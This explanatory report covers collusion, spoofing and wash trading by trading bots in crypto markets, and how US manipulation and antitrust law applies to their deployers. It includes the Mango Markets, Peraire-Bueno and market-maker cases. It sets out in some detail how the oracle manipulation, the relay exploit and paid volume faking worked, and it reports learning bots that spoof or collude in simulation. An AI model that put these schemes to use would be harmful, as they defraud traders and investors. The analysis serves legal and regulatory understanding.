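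*Remeasuring the Arbitrage and Sandwich Attacks of Maximal Extractable Value in Ethereum* (2024) looked for collusion between builders and searchers in data up to August 2023. It treated a pair as collusive if one searcher supplied more than half of the MEV activity in a builder's blocks and sent more than half of its own activity to that builder. The searchers in three such groups had median profit margins of 80.6%, 46.1% and 44.7%, which suggests that they faced little competition. But one group consisted of a firm called Boba Builder and a searcher's contract also named Boba, so they may have been parts of the same business rather than rivals who had agreed to stop competing.

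Other builders cooperate openly. Danning Sui of Flashbots, which develops MEV software, says in a presentation that the operators of BuilderNet, a shared system for building blocks, "avoid bidding against each other". The operators all have access to the same incoming transactions, and those who supply the transactions receive refunds based on how much value they add. Validators could lose if the operators would otherwise have bid against one another, but they could also gain, because a builder with access to more transactions can assemble a more valuable block. People designed and announced this arrangement, so it is not an example of bots learning to collude.

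### Counting wash trades

Wash trading doesn't require rivals to cooperate, but it can leave visible links between addresses. *Detecting unusual trading patterns on cryptocurrency exchanges by means of complexity measures* (2026) explains that these links are easier to find on decentralised exchanges, because an exchange that matches trades internally doesn't publish who traded with whom.

*A Midsummer Meme's Dream* (2025) searched for wash trading in meme coins, which are tokens that people buy mainly as jokes or to speculate. It flagged days when a token's trading volume rose by more than 500% while its price changed by less than 5%, which produced 3,264 suspected cases involving 377 tokens. Transaction records showed buying and selling without real market risk in about 94% of these tokens, though an honest market maker who buys and sells equal amounts could also appear to take no risk.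 The researchers also looked for addresses that took part in every suspected episode for a token. Such repetition is good evidence that the addresses are connected, but it can't show whether they belong to one person or a group.

Two studies of Polymarket, a blockchain-based market for bets on future events, show how much estimates of wash trading depend on the method. One of them, *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026), looked for traders dealing with themselves, including trades with the same address on both sides. Across 600 markets and 6.4 million trades, the median market had a wash-trading share of 0.97%, and the highest share was 22.2%. These figures are lower bounds because the test misses rings that pass trades around several addresses. The study cites estimates of 25–70% on unregulated token exchanges, where traders have stronger reasons to inflate volume.

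*Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) looked for rings by tracing trades that returned to their starting address within five steps. Its main comparison reports a ring share of 0.0000 in every category, although the share varied over time. Its compilers warn that nobody has checked this method against confirmed cases of wash trading. They also had to remove the 50–55% of recorded trades that involved addresses merely relaying other people's orders, because including them would greatly overstate the amount of trading.

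### The closest case to learned collusion

*Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) describes the nearest thing to real bots learning to cooperate. At the time, arbitrage bots on Ethereum bid publicly for early places in a block. To raise its bid, a bot resent its transaction with a higher fee, and the most common software required an increase of at least 12.5%. The auction ended when a miner produced the next block, after about 15 seconds on average. The losing bot usually paid part of its bid too.

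The blockchain did not keep the replaced bids, so the researchers ran six computers to record them as they travelled across the network. In nine months they collected 708 million observations of suspected arbitrage bots. In one auction in November 2018, two bots placed 42 and 43 bids within about 13 seconds. They were competing for a trade that became available after someone apparently mistyped a price, and the winner made roughly $260.

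Because the auction could end at any moment, both bots stood to gain if bids rose slowly. Ten increases of 12.5% multiply a bid by about 3.2, while ten of 70%, a size some bots used, multiply it by about 200. Daian and colleagues showed mathematically that, under conditions like Ethereum's, two bots could sustain a cooperative strategy in which they take turns raising their bids by the minimum. If one moves too early or bids too much, the other immediately bids so high that no profit remains.

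Over time, the real bots moved towards part of this pattern, and their typical bid increases settled at 12.5% and 15%. Winners of contested auctions kept most of the revenue on average, at the miners' expense. Daian and colleagues conclude that the bots were becoming more cooperative and suggest that this could happen without any communication. They do not claim that the bots cooperated perfectly or followed the model's exact strategy.

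Small increases are weak evidence of collusion, however. A bot that wants to outbid its rival as cheaply as possible will often raise its bid by the minimum too, as in the competitive strategy that Daian and colleagues call reactive counterbidding. To tell collusion from competition, someone would need to make one bot raise its bid too quickly and see whether the other punished it, as Tran and Yu did in their simulations. The bots' owners may also have changed the settings themselves, in which case the owners did the learning rather than the bots. Many other opportunities attracted only one bidder. Daian and colleagues say that private agreements could explain some of these cases, but the blockchain doesn't hold the data to confirm it.

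Searchers on Ethereum now submit sealed bids, so bots can no longer take turns in this way. Learning bots may still be well suited to the new auctions. Adadurov and colleagues describe a study that used reinforcement learning to bid for MEV on the Polygon blockchain. The learning agents captured 49% of the available profit when they joined the existing searchers, and 81% when they replaced the market leader. These results show that learning can produce a strong competitor, but they do not show whether several learning bidders would learn to keep their bids low together. If they did, the blockchain would record a series of low winning payments, but a single bidder with no serious rivals could produce the same pattern.

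## Does US law forbid collusion that nobody intended?

US law almost certainly does not forbid collusion that bots learn without anyone intending or noticing it. The rules against manipulation apply only to people who meant to mislead the market or were reckless about it, and the main antitrust rule against cartels applies only to people who agreed with each other. A person who codes a bot to rig a price breaks the same rules as one who rigs it by hand. It is harder to say whether the law covers a deployer who discovers that a bot has been colluding and leaves it running, because a bot that only holds back its orders does not deceive anyone.

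### The rules and the states of mind they require

The SEC, the CFTC and two other federal agencies all rely on statutes that ban any "manipulative or deceptive device or contrivance", according to the law firm Willkie (2019). For securities, the ban is in section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which the SEC implements through Rule 10b-5. Congress added a matching ban to the Commodity Exchange Act in 2010, and the CFTC modelled its Rule 180.1 on Rule 10b-5. Both statutes also contain bans aimed more directly at moving prices.

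| Rule | What it bans | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange Act section 9(a)(2) | A series of trades that moves a security's price or makes it look actively traded | The purpose of getting others to buy or sell |
| Exchange Act section 10(b) and Rule 10b-5 | Fraud or manipulation in connection with trading a security | Intent or, according to the federal appeals courts, recklessness |
| Commodity Exchange Act section 6(c)(1) and Rule 180.1 | Fraud or manipulation in connection with a swap, a future or the sale of a commodity | Intent or recklessness |
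| Commodity Exchange Act section 6(c)(3) and Rule 180.2 | Manipulating the price of a swap, a future or a commodity | Specific intent to create an artificial price |
| Commodity Exchange Act section 4c(a)(5)(C) | Spoofing | Intent to cancel at the time of placing the order |

The spoofing ban covers only trading on or under the rules of an exchange or similar body registered with the CFTC. Rules 180.1 and 180.2 have no such limit, so they can apply to someone who trades ETH through a pool that no company runs.

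The CFTC's 2011 release on Rules 180.1 and 180.2 defines recklessness as conduct so far below ordinary care that "it is very difficult to believe the actor was not aware" of it. The agency doesn't have to prove that the trader actually knew, that the price moved, or that anyone lost money, and a failed attempt is still a violation. But negligence and honest mistakes never violate either rule.

Rule 180.2 is narrower. The rule itself, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibition on price manipulation* (2011), is a single sentence that does not define manipulation. The CFTC therefore uses a test from earlier cases, under which it must prove four things:

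1. The trader had the ability to influence market prices.
2. The trader specifically intended to create a price that did not reflect legitimate supply and demand.
3. The price was artificial.
4. The trader caused it to be artificial.

To prove attempted manipulation, the CFTC has to show only that someone intended to affect the price and took some step towards doing so. Recklessness is not enough under this rule, because the CFTC wanted to avoid penalising legitimate trading that involves no fraud.

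The two bots that each bought 3,000 tokens instead of 4,000 could influence the price, and by buying less they kept it $2 below the competitive level. If this made the price artificial, their conduct meets every element of the test except intent. A bot has no intent in the legal sense, so the remaining question is what its deployer intended.

### Reading intent from a program

The leading US case on intent and trading software concerns Michael Coscia, a futures trader who hired a programmer to write two programs. In one copper futures trade, his software offered five contracts slightly above the market price, then placed large bids at rising prices until someone bought the five. It then bid for five contracts at a lower price and offered 184, which pushed the price down. It cancelled the large offers as soon as it had bought the five back. The round trip took about two-thirds of a second.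 Over about ten weeks in 2011, Coscia repeated the pattern tens of thousands of times and made $1.4 million. A jury convicted him of spoofing and commodities fraud, and the trial judge sentenced him to three years in prison.

Coscia appealed, arguing that his orders were real because anyone could have accepted them. Judge Ripple (2017), in *USA v. Michael Coscia*, upheld the convictions, relying on several kinds of evidence:

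- The programmer testified that Coscia had asked for software that acted "like a decoy".
- The software cancelled the large orders after a set time, usually milliseconds, or as soon as another trader accepted part of one or the small order was complete.
- On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, other traders filled 35.61% of his small orders but only 0.08% of his large ones.
- Only 0.57% of his large orders stayed open for more than a second, compared with 65% of those from other high-frequency traders.

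Coscia also pointed out that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders. Ripple replied that the crime depends on what the trader intends when placing the order. An honest trader cancels because something has changed since placing the order, whereas a spoofer never wants it to fill. A jury may infer intent from all the circumstances, so no single piece of evidence had to prove it.

The CFTC had earlier asked Coscia why only his large orders had rules for cancelling them when they were about to fill. "That's just how it was programmed," he answered. This was a poor defence because he had commissioned the program, but the deployer of a learning bot might truthfully say something similar. Byrd's learning bot spoofed in simulation although nobody had asked it for a decoy or given it a rule for cancelling large orders. Its order records might look as suspicious as Coscia's, but they would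 be much stronger evidence of what the bot did than of what its deployer wanted.

An investigator would have to look for intent elsewhere, such as in the rewards the deployer chose, pre-launch test results, and messages about why the bot was making money. A deployer who instructs a language-model agent in plain English may leave better evidence than Coscia did. Without such records, the case would depend on when the deployer learned what the bot was doing.

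### When is a price artificial?

Even clear proof that someone wanted to move a price may not be enough to establish liability. In *CFTC v. Wilson*, the CFTC sued the trader Donald Wilson and his company DRW over an interest rate futures contract that DRW considered underpriced. The exchange set the contract's daily settlement price partly from bids in the last minutes of trading. That price determined how much holders of open contracts owed each other each day, so DRW, which had bought many of the contracts, gained when the price rose. During 2011, DRW repeatedly bid above the price the exchange would otherwise have used.

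Judge Richard Sullivan ruled against the CFTC in 2018 after a trial without a jury. Goelman (2019), in *Decision in DRW Makes It Even Harder For The CFTC To Prove*, notes that Wilson admitted trying to move the price and succeeded. Sullivan still found no artificial price. DRW was willing to trade at the prices it bid and believed the contract was worth more, so its bids were part of legitimate demand. The CFTC could not prove that the price was artificial merely by showing that DRW wanted it to rise, because that would merge intent and artificial price, two of the four elements.

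Some behaviour is suspicious enough to make the price look artificial without much economic analysis. The CFTC's release gives the example of a trader who deliberately trades at worse prices than the market offers to shift an average that determines a settlement price. Bots that each buy 3,000 tokens do not do this, since they buy at the going price and make money on every token.

The DRW decision therefore helps the deployers of colluding bots. If Wilson was allowed to try to raise a price with genuine bids, a deployer whose bot places genuine but smaller orders seems less likely to be liable. But DRW was not accused of holding back together with a rival. A court could decide that demand is not legitimate when rivals have deliberately restricted it together, especially if they agreed to do so.

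Sullivan & Cromwell's *CFTC v. Wilson* (2018) warns that the decision's effect on Rule 180.1, the fraud-based rule from 2010, is unclear. The CFTC could try to use that rule, which requires only recklessness, but lawyers at Clifford Chance argue that recklessness cannot be the standard for genuine trades on an open market. Purpose may be the only difference between an ordinary purchase and a manipulative one, and a deployer can't be reckless about their own purpose. If courts accept this argument, the rule will remain useful against bots that place fake orders or spread false claims, but not against bots that place real orders that are too small.

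### Three bots and their deployers

Suppose a deployer codes a bot to buy ETH from a small pool just before a contract takes its price from that pool. The deployer meant to create a false price and wrote that plan into the code. Rule 180.2 fits this conduct, and so does Rule 180.1 if the scheme deceived anyone. The case doesn't require a new theory of machine intent, though the prosecution of Avraham Eisenberg shows that a trial over a similar DeFi scheme can still be difficult.

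A deployer who never told a bot to collude or manipulate may later see it doing so and let it run. If the bot is spoofing, the deployer's legal position worsens with the first report showing that the bot's large orders almost never fill. Keeping it running after that looks at least reckless, and perhaps intentional. Refusing to read the report would not reliably protect the deployer, since courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

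At a trading firm, one employee may know how the bot works while another sees the unusual order records, and neither may understand that the bot is spoofing. US courts disagree about whether they can combine what several employees knew to find that a company committed fraud. In its 2011 release, the CFTC refused to rule out this approach, reasoning that it gives companies a motive to maintain good internal communication and controls.

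If the bot has only learned to buy 3,000 tokens instead of 4,000, it may make little legal difference that the deployer has noticed. The deployer now knows that the bot earns more than it would under competition, but the bot's orders still give other traders no false information. The CFTC's release confirms that silence isn't deceptive unless the trader already has a duty to disclose, and that traders may keep lawfully obtained information about market conditions to themselves. A deployer may therefore be able to profit knowingly from tacit collusion without committing fraud. That could change if the deployer adjusted the bot to punish a rival with trades meant to distort the price, or contacted the rival's deployer to keep the arrangement going.

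The last deployer's bot over-prunes, meaning that bad luck during training made it avoid large orders, and nobody notices. This deployer didn't intend to affect the price, didn't ignore an obvious danger and didn't deceive anyone. Better testing might have revealed the mistake, but a failure to test is at most negligence here, which none of the five rules in the table covers.

### Antitrust law needs an agreement

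Antitrust law seems a more natural source of rules against cartels. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. It does not require fraud, so genuine orders are no defence. Courts treat price-fixing agreements between rivals as illegal without asking whether the prices were reasonable.

Agreeing to hold back trades can break this law. In 2015, Citicorp, JPMorgan Chase, Barclays and Royal Bank of Scotland pleaded guilty to conspiring to fix the prices of dollars and euros. Their traders had used a private chat room that some of them called "The Cartel". According to the US Justice Department, they sometimes agreed not to buy or sell, to avoid moving the exchange rate against a member who still had a position to close. A New York jury acquitted three of the traders in 2018, so even saved chat messages don't guarantee that individuals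 will be convicted.

Without an agreement, the same restraint is usually legal. US courts allow a firm to watch its rivals and choose a high price because it expects them to do the same, even if all the firms see that this benefits them. Plaintiffs can use parallel behaviour as evidence of an agreement, but they also need other evidence, such as messages between the firms or conduct that would make no sense for a firm acting alone.

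Tacitly colluding bots can each pass up the larger profit from cheating without any agreement. A bot may hold back because it predicts that its rival would punish it, while an over-pruning bot does so because it wrongly estimates that the larger order would earn less. Dou and colleagues therefore conclude that collusion of the kind they simulated falls outside current antitrust enforcement. They add that section 1 does apply to trading cartels in general, and that the Justice Department and the SEC can both pursue conduct that manipulates a market and suppresses competition.

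In 1962, the antitrust scholar Donald Turner gave a practical reason for the agreement requirement. He argued that a court could not sensibly order firms to ignore how their rivals would respond, because a rational firm has to consider this when it sets a price. The argument is weaker for software, since a judge could order a deployer to delete a bot's memory of past prices. Deleting that memory ended punishment-based collusion in Dou and colleagues' simulations, but it would not stop collusion from over-pruning, which doesn't depend on it.

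Deployers can also reach an agreement through their choice of software. If a vendor told several trading firms that its bot would keep orders small as long as they all used it, and they adopted it on that understanding, a court could infer an agreement even if the firms never spoke to each other. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Supreme Court inferred an agreement among film distributors that had all received the same letter proposing higher cinema prices. Renting the same language model as a competitor would not be enough without such an understanding.

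### The dealers who avoided odd eighths

In the early 1990s, dealers on the US stock exchange Nasdaq were in a similar position to these bots. They could quote most shares in steps of one eighth of a dollar. *Why do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie and Schultz, 1994) examined 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks and found that in 70 of them, dealers almost never used odd eighths such as $20⅛ or $20⅜. This kept the gap between the best bid and the best offer at 25 cents or more, when it could have been 12.5 cents. A customer who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would lose at least $250 instead of $125.

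Christie and Schultz suggested that the dealers might be colluding tacitly. Newspapers reported the findings in late May 1994, and on 27 May dealers in Microsoft, Amgen and Cisco sharply increased their use of odd eighths. Spreads in those stocks fell by almost half. This sudden change made an innocent explanation harder to believe, though some economists still argued that traders naturally prefer rounder numbers.

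The statistics prompted the investigation but were not conclusive. The Justice Department listened to thousands of hours of recorded telephone calls, in which some dealers pressed others not to narrow their spreads. In 1996, it sued 24 firms, alleging that they had followed a common understanding about quotes. The firms settled without admitting wrongdoing and had to record and review a sample of their traders' calls. Dealers later paid about $1 billion to settle lawsuits by investors. From 1997, the SEC generally required dealers to display customers' orders that offered better prices than their own.

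Learning bots could keep spreads wide without any telephone calls, as Colliard and colleagues' market makers did in simulation. Publicity would not affect them in the same way, because news coverage doesn't change the values in a bot's Q-table, though it might make it hard for a deployer to claim ignorance afterwards. The SEC's change to the rules on displaying orders could put pressure on wide spreads whether people or bots had set them, without anyone having to prove an agreement.

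### When securities law displaces antitrust law

An investor who brought the Nasdaq lawsuit today would face another obstacle. In *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007), investors accused ten investment banks of agreeing to impose improper terms on buyers of newly issued shares, including that they buy more shares later at rising prices. The Supreme Court dismissed the antitrust case without deciding whether the banks had done this. It held that antitrust law gives way where applying it would be clearly incompatible with securities law, and it considered four questions:

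- whether the SEC has authority over the conduct
- whether the SEC uses that authority
- whether applying both sets of law could lead to conflicting standards
- whether the conduct is at the heart of what securities law regulates

The Court worried that judges and juries, who lack the SEC's expertise, would struggle to tell forbidden cooperation from cooperation that helps the market, and that fear of lawsuits would deter helpful cooperation.

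A similar argument could protect the deployers of bots that collude in tokenised shares. The SEC has authority over share trading, and a jury might well struggle to tell collusion from ordinary caution about moving the price. Investors could then have no remedy if SEC rules also failed to cover the conduct. However, the banks in *Billing* were accused of practices that the SEC already disapproved of and was actively policing. A court might be less willing to displace antitrust law if the SEC had no rule on learned collusion for antitrust law to conflict with.

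*Billing* concerned securities, and its reasoning is harder to apply to commodities. In *Strobl v. New York Mercantile Exchange* (1985), a potato futures case, a federal appeals court held that a trader could sue over price manipulation under both antitrust law and the Commodity Exchange Act. An agreement between two deployers to hold back their ETH orders is therefore more exposed to an antitrust suit than the same agreement about tokenised shares. If there is no agreement, the type of asset makes no difference under section 1.

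### Is there a gap in the law?

Several legal scholars think that learning bots expose a serious gap in the law. Yadav (2016), in *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets*, argues that algorithmic trading strains all three of the usual liability standards: intent, negligence and strict liability. Fletcher (2021), in *Deterring Algorithmic Manipulation*, focuses on intent. An algorithm can't form it, and the intent of the person behind the algorithm is very hard to prove except in the worst cases, so the threat of punishment deters much less. Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl (2021), in *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets*, extend the concern from manipulation to tacit collusion and add that opaque learning systems make causation difficult to prove.

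Hall (2026), in *Agentic AI and securities law*, argues that securities law depends on finding out "who decided what, and why", and that there may be no clear answer when an agent plans and trades for long periods without human direction. He calls this problem "the vanishing defendant". He says it also affects the law on manipulation, which has always centred on someone who intends to mislead the market.

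Others expect existing law to cover most of the harm. In a speech at Yale Law School in February 2024, Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, distinguished between harm that someone programs an AI system to do, predictable harm and truly unpredictable harm. Existing law can deal with programmed harm directly. For predictable harm, he suggested asking whether the deployer knowingly or recklessly disregarded the risks. He thought most opportunities for AI to deceive or manipulate fell into these two groups for the time being.

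On this view, more conduct should count as reckless as people learn more about what bots do. When Byrd showed in 2022 that a bot rewarded for profit could learn to spoof, few deployers could have been expected to know this. A firm that now lets a learning bot place and cancel orders, and never checks how many of them fill, has less of an excuse. Before the 2011 rules, the Petroleum Marketers Association of America, a trade group, told the CFTC that a recklessness standard should bring stricter duties of care for firms using automated trading. It also asked for detailed controls, including logs and notices of major code changes. The CFTC declined to set such standards in that rule, but said that a failure to supervise could be part of the evidence of a violation.

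Agency law, which makes people and companies responsible for those who act for them, is of limited help when a bot does the trading. If an employee spoofs as part of the job, the Commodity Exchange Act treats both the act and the intent as the company's. But the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as a tool of the person using it rather than as an agent. The deployer therefore can't avoid responsibility for the trades by blaming the bot. However, a tool has no intent that the law could attribute to its user, so the regulator still has to prove the deployer's own state of mind.

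A firm can breach a duty to supervise without intending any harm. Firms registered with the CFTC must supervise their trading diligently, and brokers that give customers direct access to stock exchanges must have controls on the orders they send. The CFTC's *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* require futures exchanges to have rules to prevent and detect disruptions from electronic trading, and refer to an exchange notice that bans disruptive messages sent recklessly as well as intentionally. A firm can breach these duties by monitoring a spoofing bot badly, but the duties don't make smaller orders a violation. Many also apply only to registered firms, so they wouldn't cover a person who connects a bot directly to a pool.

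Defenders of existing law have the stronger argument on spoofing, wash trading and other conduct that creates a false impression. Such conduct is already illegal, trading records can reveal it, and a deployer who has seen those records will find it hard to plead ignorance. The defenders' argument is much weaker for bots that only hold back. Lowering the standard of intent would not close that gap by itself, because even a deployer who knew everything could truthfully say that each order was real and that nobody had agreed to anything.

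## How have US manipulation cases over decentralised trading turned out?

US prosecutors have won guilty pleas over bots that faked trading volume, but they have lost the two cases that tested whether a trader can defraud software. In both, the judge found no false statement that could support a wire fraud conviction. People planned the schemes in all these cases, so none tested whether the law covers collusion that bots learn on their own.

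### Mango Markets

Mango Markets was an exchange on the Solana blockchain where people could trade futures-like contracts and borrow against the value of their accounts. Its software took the price of its own token, MNGO, from three other exchanges. On 11 October 2022, a trader named Avraham Eisenberg manipulated that benchmark and withdrew about $110 million:

1. He put about $5 million into each of two accounts. One account then sold the other contracts on roughly 480 million MNGO at about 4 cents each, so one would gain whatever the other lost.
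2. He spent a few million dollars buying MNGO on the exchanges that supplied the price. The token was thinly traded, and its price rose more than tenfold in about half an hour.
3. Every 10-cent rise added about $48 million to the account that had bought the contracts. The other account lost the same amount on paper, but it held only $5 million, so Eisenberg could abandon it.
4. He borrowed other users' deposits against the paper gains and withdrew them. The price of MNGO then collapsed, leaving too little collateral to cover the loans.

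Within days of the trades, Eisenberg wrote on Twitter that he had been involved and called them "legal open market actions, using the protocol as designed". He also returned about $67 million under a deal that Mango's token holders had approved.

The CFTC and the SEC both sued Avraham Eisenberg in January 2023. Federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged him with commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud, and a jury convicted him on all three counts in April 2024. The Justice Department described the case as its first involving open-market manipulation in cryptocurrency. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) uses that term for schemes carried out entirely through trading, with no allegedly fraudulent statements. In such cases, according to the law firm, prosecutors often argue that the trades themselves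 implied something false.

On 23 May 2025, Judge Arun Subramanian acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud. Prosecutors had argued that he misled Mango about the value of his collateral, and that by "borrowing" he implied he would repay. But Mango's software let anyone withdraw money if their account's calculated value was high enough. Mango didn't require borrowers to promise repayment and had no rule against manipulation, so the evidence didn't show that Eisenberg had made false representations to the platform (Bloomberg Law, *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case*, 2025).

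Subramanian did not find that Eisenberg's trades were lawful, so his ruling is narrower than the slogan "code is law", which treats anything a program allows as permitted. If Mango had made its users promise not to manipulate prices, a user who intended to break that promise might have committed fraud. A DeFi developer could add such terms to a front end, though they might not bind someone whose bot calls the smart contract directly.

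Subramanian threw out the two commodities convictions because the trial had been held in the wrong place. The US Constitution requires a criminal trial to take place where the crime was committed, and Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico. Prosecutors pointed to links with New York, including a Mango user who lived in the court's district, but the judge found them too weak. The place of the crime is easier to establish on an ordinary exchange because the exchange has a location. Prosecutors tried Michael Coscia, the futures trader convicted of spoofing, in Chicago, where the Chicago Mercantile Exchange is based. Mango's software ran on a network of computers with no central location, so the trader's location mattered much more.

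The Supreme Court confirmed in *Smith v. United States* (2023) that a mistake about venue does not prevent a second trial, so prosecutors could charge Eisenberg with manipulation again in a proper district. They could also appeal the wire fraud acquittal, because a successful appeal would restore the jury's verdict without a new trial. In November 2026, the crypto news site Protos still described the charges as overturned.

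The ruling leaves the manipulation charge largely intact. Eisenberg bought tokens to raise a price that determined his own payout, and the CFTC's Rule 180.2 covers deliberate price manipulation even if nobody makes a false statement. Despite his acquittal, someone who deploys a bot to do the same thing could still face a manipulation charge.

### The brothers who trapped sandwich bots

The second case also involved people who exploited software, but most of that software belonged to other traders. Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, brothers who had studied at MIT, ran validators on Ethereum. In April 2023, they took about $25 million from sandwich bots, which buy just before someone else's large purchase and sell just after it.

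An intermediary called a relay normally hides a block's contents from the validator until the validator has signed a commitment to publish the block unchanged. The sandwich bots depended on this arrangement, because anyone who saw their trades early could interfere with them.

BTC-ECHO's *Ethereum* explains how the brothers got around it. They posted eight bait transactions that looked like large purchases, timed for when one of their validators would propose a block. Several bots prepared to buy the same tokens first. The validator then sent the relay a signed commitment with two important fields set to zero, which meant the block could never be valid. The relay didn't check those fields, so it released the bots' trades anyway.

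The Ethereum network checked the block and rejected it, which gave the brothers time to publish one of their own. They kept the bots' purchases but replaced the bait with large sales of the same tokens, which they had bought in advance.

The earlier pool of 100 ETH and 200,000 USDC shows why this was so profitable. Suppose a bot spends 10,000 USDC on 4.76 ETH, expecting a victim to buy next and push the price up. Instead, the next trader sells 100 ETH and receives about 107,560 USDC, which is 7,560 more than if the bot had not bought first. The bot then gets back only about 2,440 USDC for its ETH, and nearly all of the money it lost has gone to the seller.

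In the real case, the bots ended up with almost worthless tokens. The brothers' validator paid a penalty of about 1 ETH, then worth $1,800, according to Protos' *$25 million Ethereum MEV exploit puts ‘Code Is Law’ on trial*.

Prosecutors charged the brothers in May 2024 with wire fraud and with conspiracy to commit wire fraud and money laundering. Protos later listed a further charge of conspiracy to receive stolen property. The prosecution had evidence that the brothers expected trouble. They had set up two companies beforehand, moved the proceeds through several wallets, and searched online for "how to wash crypto" and for exchanges that did not check customers' identities. They were still identified, and foreign authorities froze $3 million of the money.

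The brothers argued that Ethereum has no central authority and relies on economic incentives to guide behaviour. If those incentives failed to prevent the trades, they said, that was a flaw in the system rather than fraud. They also said they had made no promise to the bots' owners, who were themselves trying to profit at other traders' expense.

Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial in November 2025 after the jury could not agree on a verdict. On 16 November 2026, she acquitted both brothers on all charges. UA.News' *US court acquits brothers in $25M Ethereum case* describes the acquittal as the end of the US government's first criminal case about MEV.

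Clarke looked for a false statement that mattered to the person or system receiving it. She found none in the bait transactions, because a trader who posts a purchase publicly isn't promising that it will be included in a block or agreeing to let a bot sandwich it. The false signature came closer to a lie, but the relay never checked the two false fields, so they had no effect on what it did.

Her reasoning about the signature is debatable. The relay would have released nothing without a signed commitment, so it arguably relied on the commitment as a whole, even though it ignored the false fields. The ruling also depends on the relay's poor checks. Prosecutors would have a stronger case where software read a false entry and released information because of it.

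Prosecutors had also suggested that anyone who runs a validator implicitly promises to run it honestly. Protos' *Code is Law* reports that Peter Van Valkenburgh of Coin Center, a group that campaigns on crypto policy, feared this would let the government "impose its own code of conduct on Ethereum validators". Clarke rejected the theory, describing Ethereum as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use", without the safeguards of a regulated market.

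Like Subramanian, she did not endorse the conduct. She wrote that the brothers may have frustrated the purpose of the relay software, and she left open whether they had committed crimes that prosecutors had not charged. Those could include manipulation under commodities law, though that charge would be difficult in its own way because the bots, not the brothers, pushed up the price.

An appeals court is unlikely to review her reasoning. In *United States v. Martin Linen Supply* (1977), the Supreme Court held that the government can't appeal when a judge acquits defendants after a jury fails to reach a verdict, because a successful appeal would lead to a second trial. Her decision does not bind other judges, so another trial court could find that a signature sent to a relay is a material false statement.

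Both rulings suggest that colluding bots would be hard to accuse of making false promises. If sending bait transactions involved no promise to the bots that fell for them, it is hard to see what false promise placing a genuine but smaller order could involve.

### Market makers that sold fake volume

The market-maker cases ended differently because the people misled were investors. In October 2024, federal prosecutors in Boston announced charges against 18 people and companies over wash trading and other manipulation of crypto tokens. Four of the companies were market makers: Gotbit, CLS Global, ZM Quant and MyTrade. The SEC filed related civil cases against the first three.

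Besides ordinary market making, these firms sold the appearance of an active market. A token's promoters could pay for a certain amount of trading, and the firm's bots would produce it by trading between wallets the firm controlled. The resulting volume figures appeared on the websites that investors use to compare tokens. High volume could also help a token get listed on larger exchanges.

Faking volume in this way can be very cheap on a decentralised exchange. At a 0.3% trading fee, bots pay $1,800, plus the cost of using the blockchain, to create $600,000 of volume. If the token's promoters supplied most of the pool, they get most of the trading fees back.

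In an undercover investigation, the FBI set up a company and an Ethereum token, both called NexFundAI, and presented them as a project combining finance and artificial intelligence. Agents posing as customers asked market makers for help with trading. Prosecutors charged ZM Quant, CLS Global and MyTrade with wash trading the token or conspiring to do so. In recorded video calls, a CLS employee explained how the firm's software would trade from many wallets to make the activity look natural, and acknowledged that this was wash trading.

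The case against Gotbit involved real clients' tokens. Gotbit's founder, Aleksei Andriunin, had described in a 2019 interview how he developed code to create fake volume. The firm also kept spreadsheets comparing its bots' trading volume with the volume from other traders. Records like these are much better evidence of intent than the trades alone.

| Defendant | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Gotbit | Guilty plea; forfeited about $23 million and received five years' probation |
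| Aleksei Andriunin, Gotbit's founder | Extradited from Portugal; guilty plea; eight months in prison |
| CLS Global | Guilty plea; about $428,000 in fines and seized cryptocurrency, and three years' probation during which it may not serve US crypto markets |
| Liu Zhou, MyTrade's founder | Guilty plea |

ZM Quant and two of its employees also faced charges. The cases against overseas firms depended partly on cooperation from other countries, because US courts don't begin a criminal trial without the defendant. The SEC, however, can ask for a default judgment if a company ignores its lawsuit.

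Because of the pleas, no court had to decide whether following the exchange's rules is a defence to this kind of wash trading. The defence would have been weak, because although an automated market maker allows one person to trade from two wallets, the firms used those trades to give investors a false picture of demand. Eisenberg, by contrast, was accused of misleading a program that did not require any information about his intentions.

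An undercover token would also be a poor way to find bots that have learned to collude. Investigators can record a salesperson offering to fake volume, but the deployer of a bot that has learned to place small orders may have nothing to offer or confess. Investigators could instead use a token to watch how bots respond to one another, which would be closer to Tran and Yu's forced-cheating experiments.

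### Priorities and staff in 2025 and 2026

All three sets of cases began before the Trump administration changed the government's approach to crypto enforcement. In April 2025, Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche disbanded the Justice Department's National Cryptocurrency Enforcement Team. He told prosecutors to stop using criminal charges to regulate the industry and to focus on people who defraud crypto investors or use crypto for crimes such as terrorism and drug trafficking. Caroline Pham, then the CFTC's acting chairman, told her enforcement staff to follow the same policy.

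Fraud cases continued after Blanche's memo. Prosecutors took the Peraire-Bueno brothers to trial six months later, and the Gotbit case ended in a prison sentence. But one part of the memo could make manipulation on decentralised exchanges harder to prosecute. It discouraged charges under securities or commodities law if prosecutors would have to prove that a token was a security or commodity and another charge, such as wire fraud, would be adequate. Wire fraud requires a material false statement, which the judges found missing in both the Mango and Peraire-Bueno cases. The charge still suits cases against firms that fake volume to deceive investors.

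The SEC made a similar shift. In February 2025, it replaced its crypto enforcement unit with a Cyber and Emerging Technologies Unit of about 30 specialists, who also cover fraud involving artificial intelligence. In 2022, it had planned 50 positions for the old unit. The SEC also dropped its lawsuit against the exchange Coinbase, which was about registration rather than manipulation. In February 2025, SEC staff also said that meme coins are typically not securities, so wash trading in them may fall outside the SEC's authority. The CFTC could still pursue it if the coin counts as a commodity.

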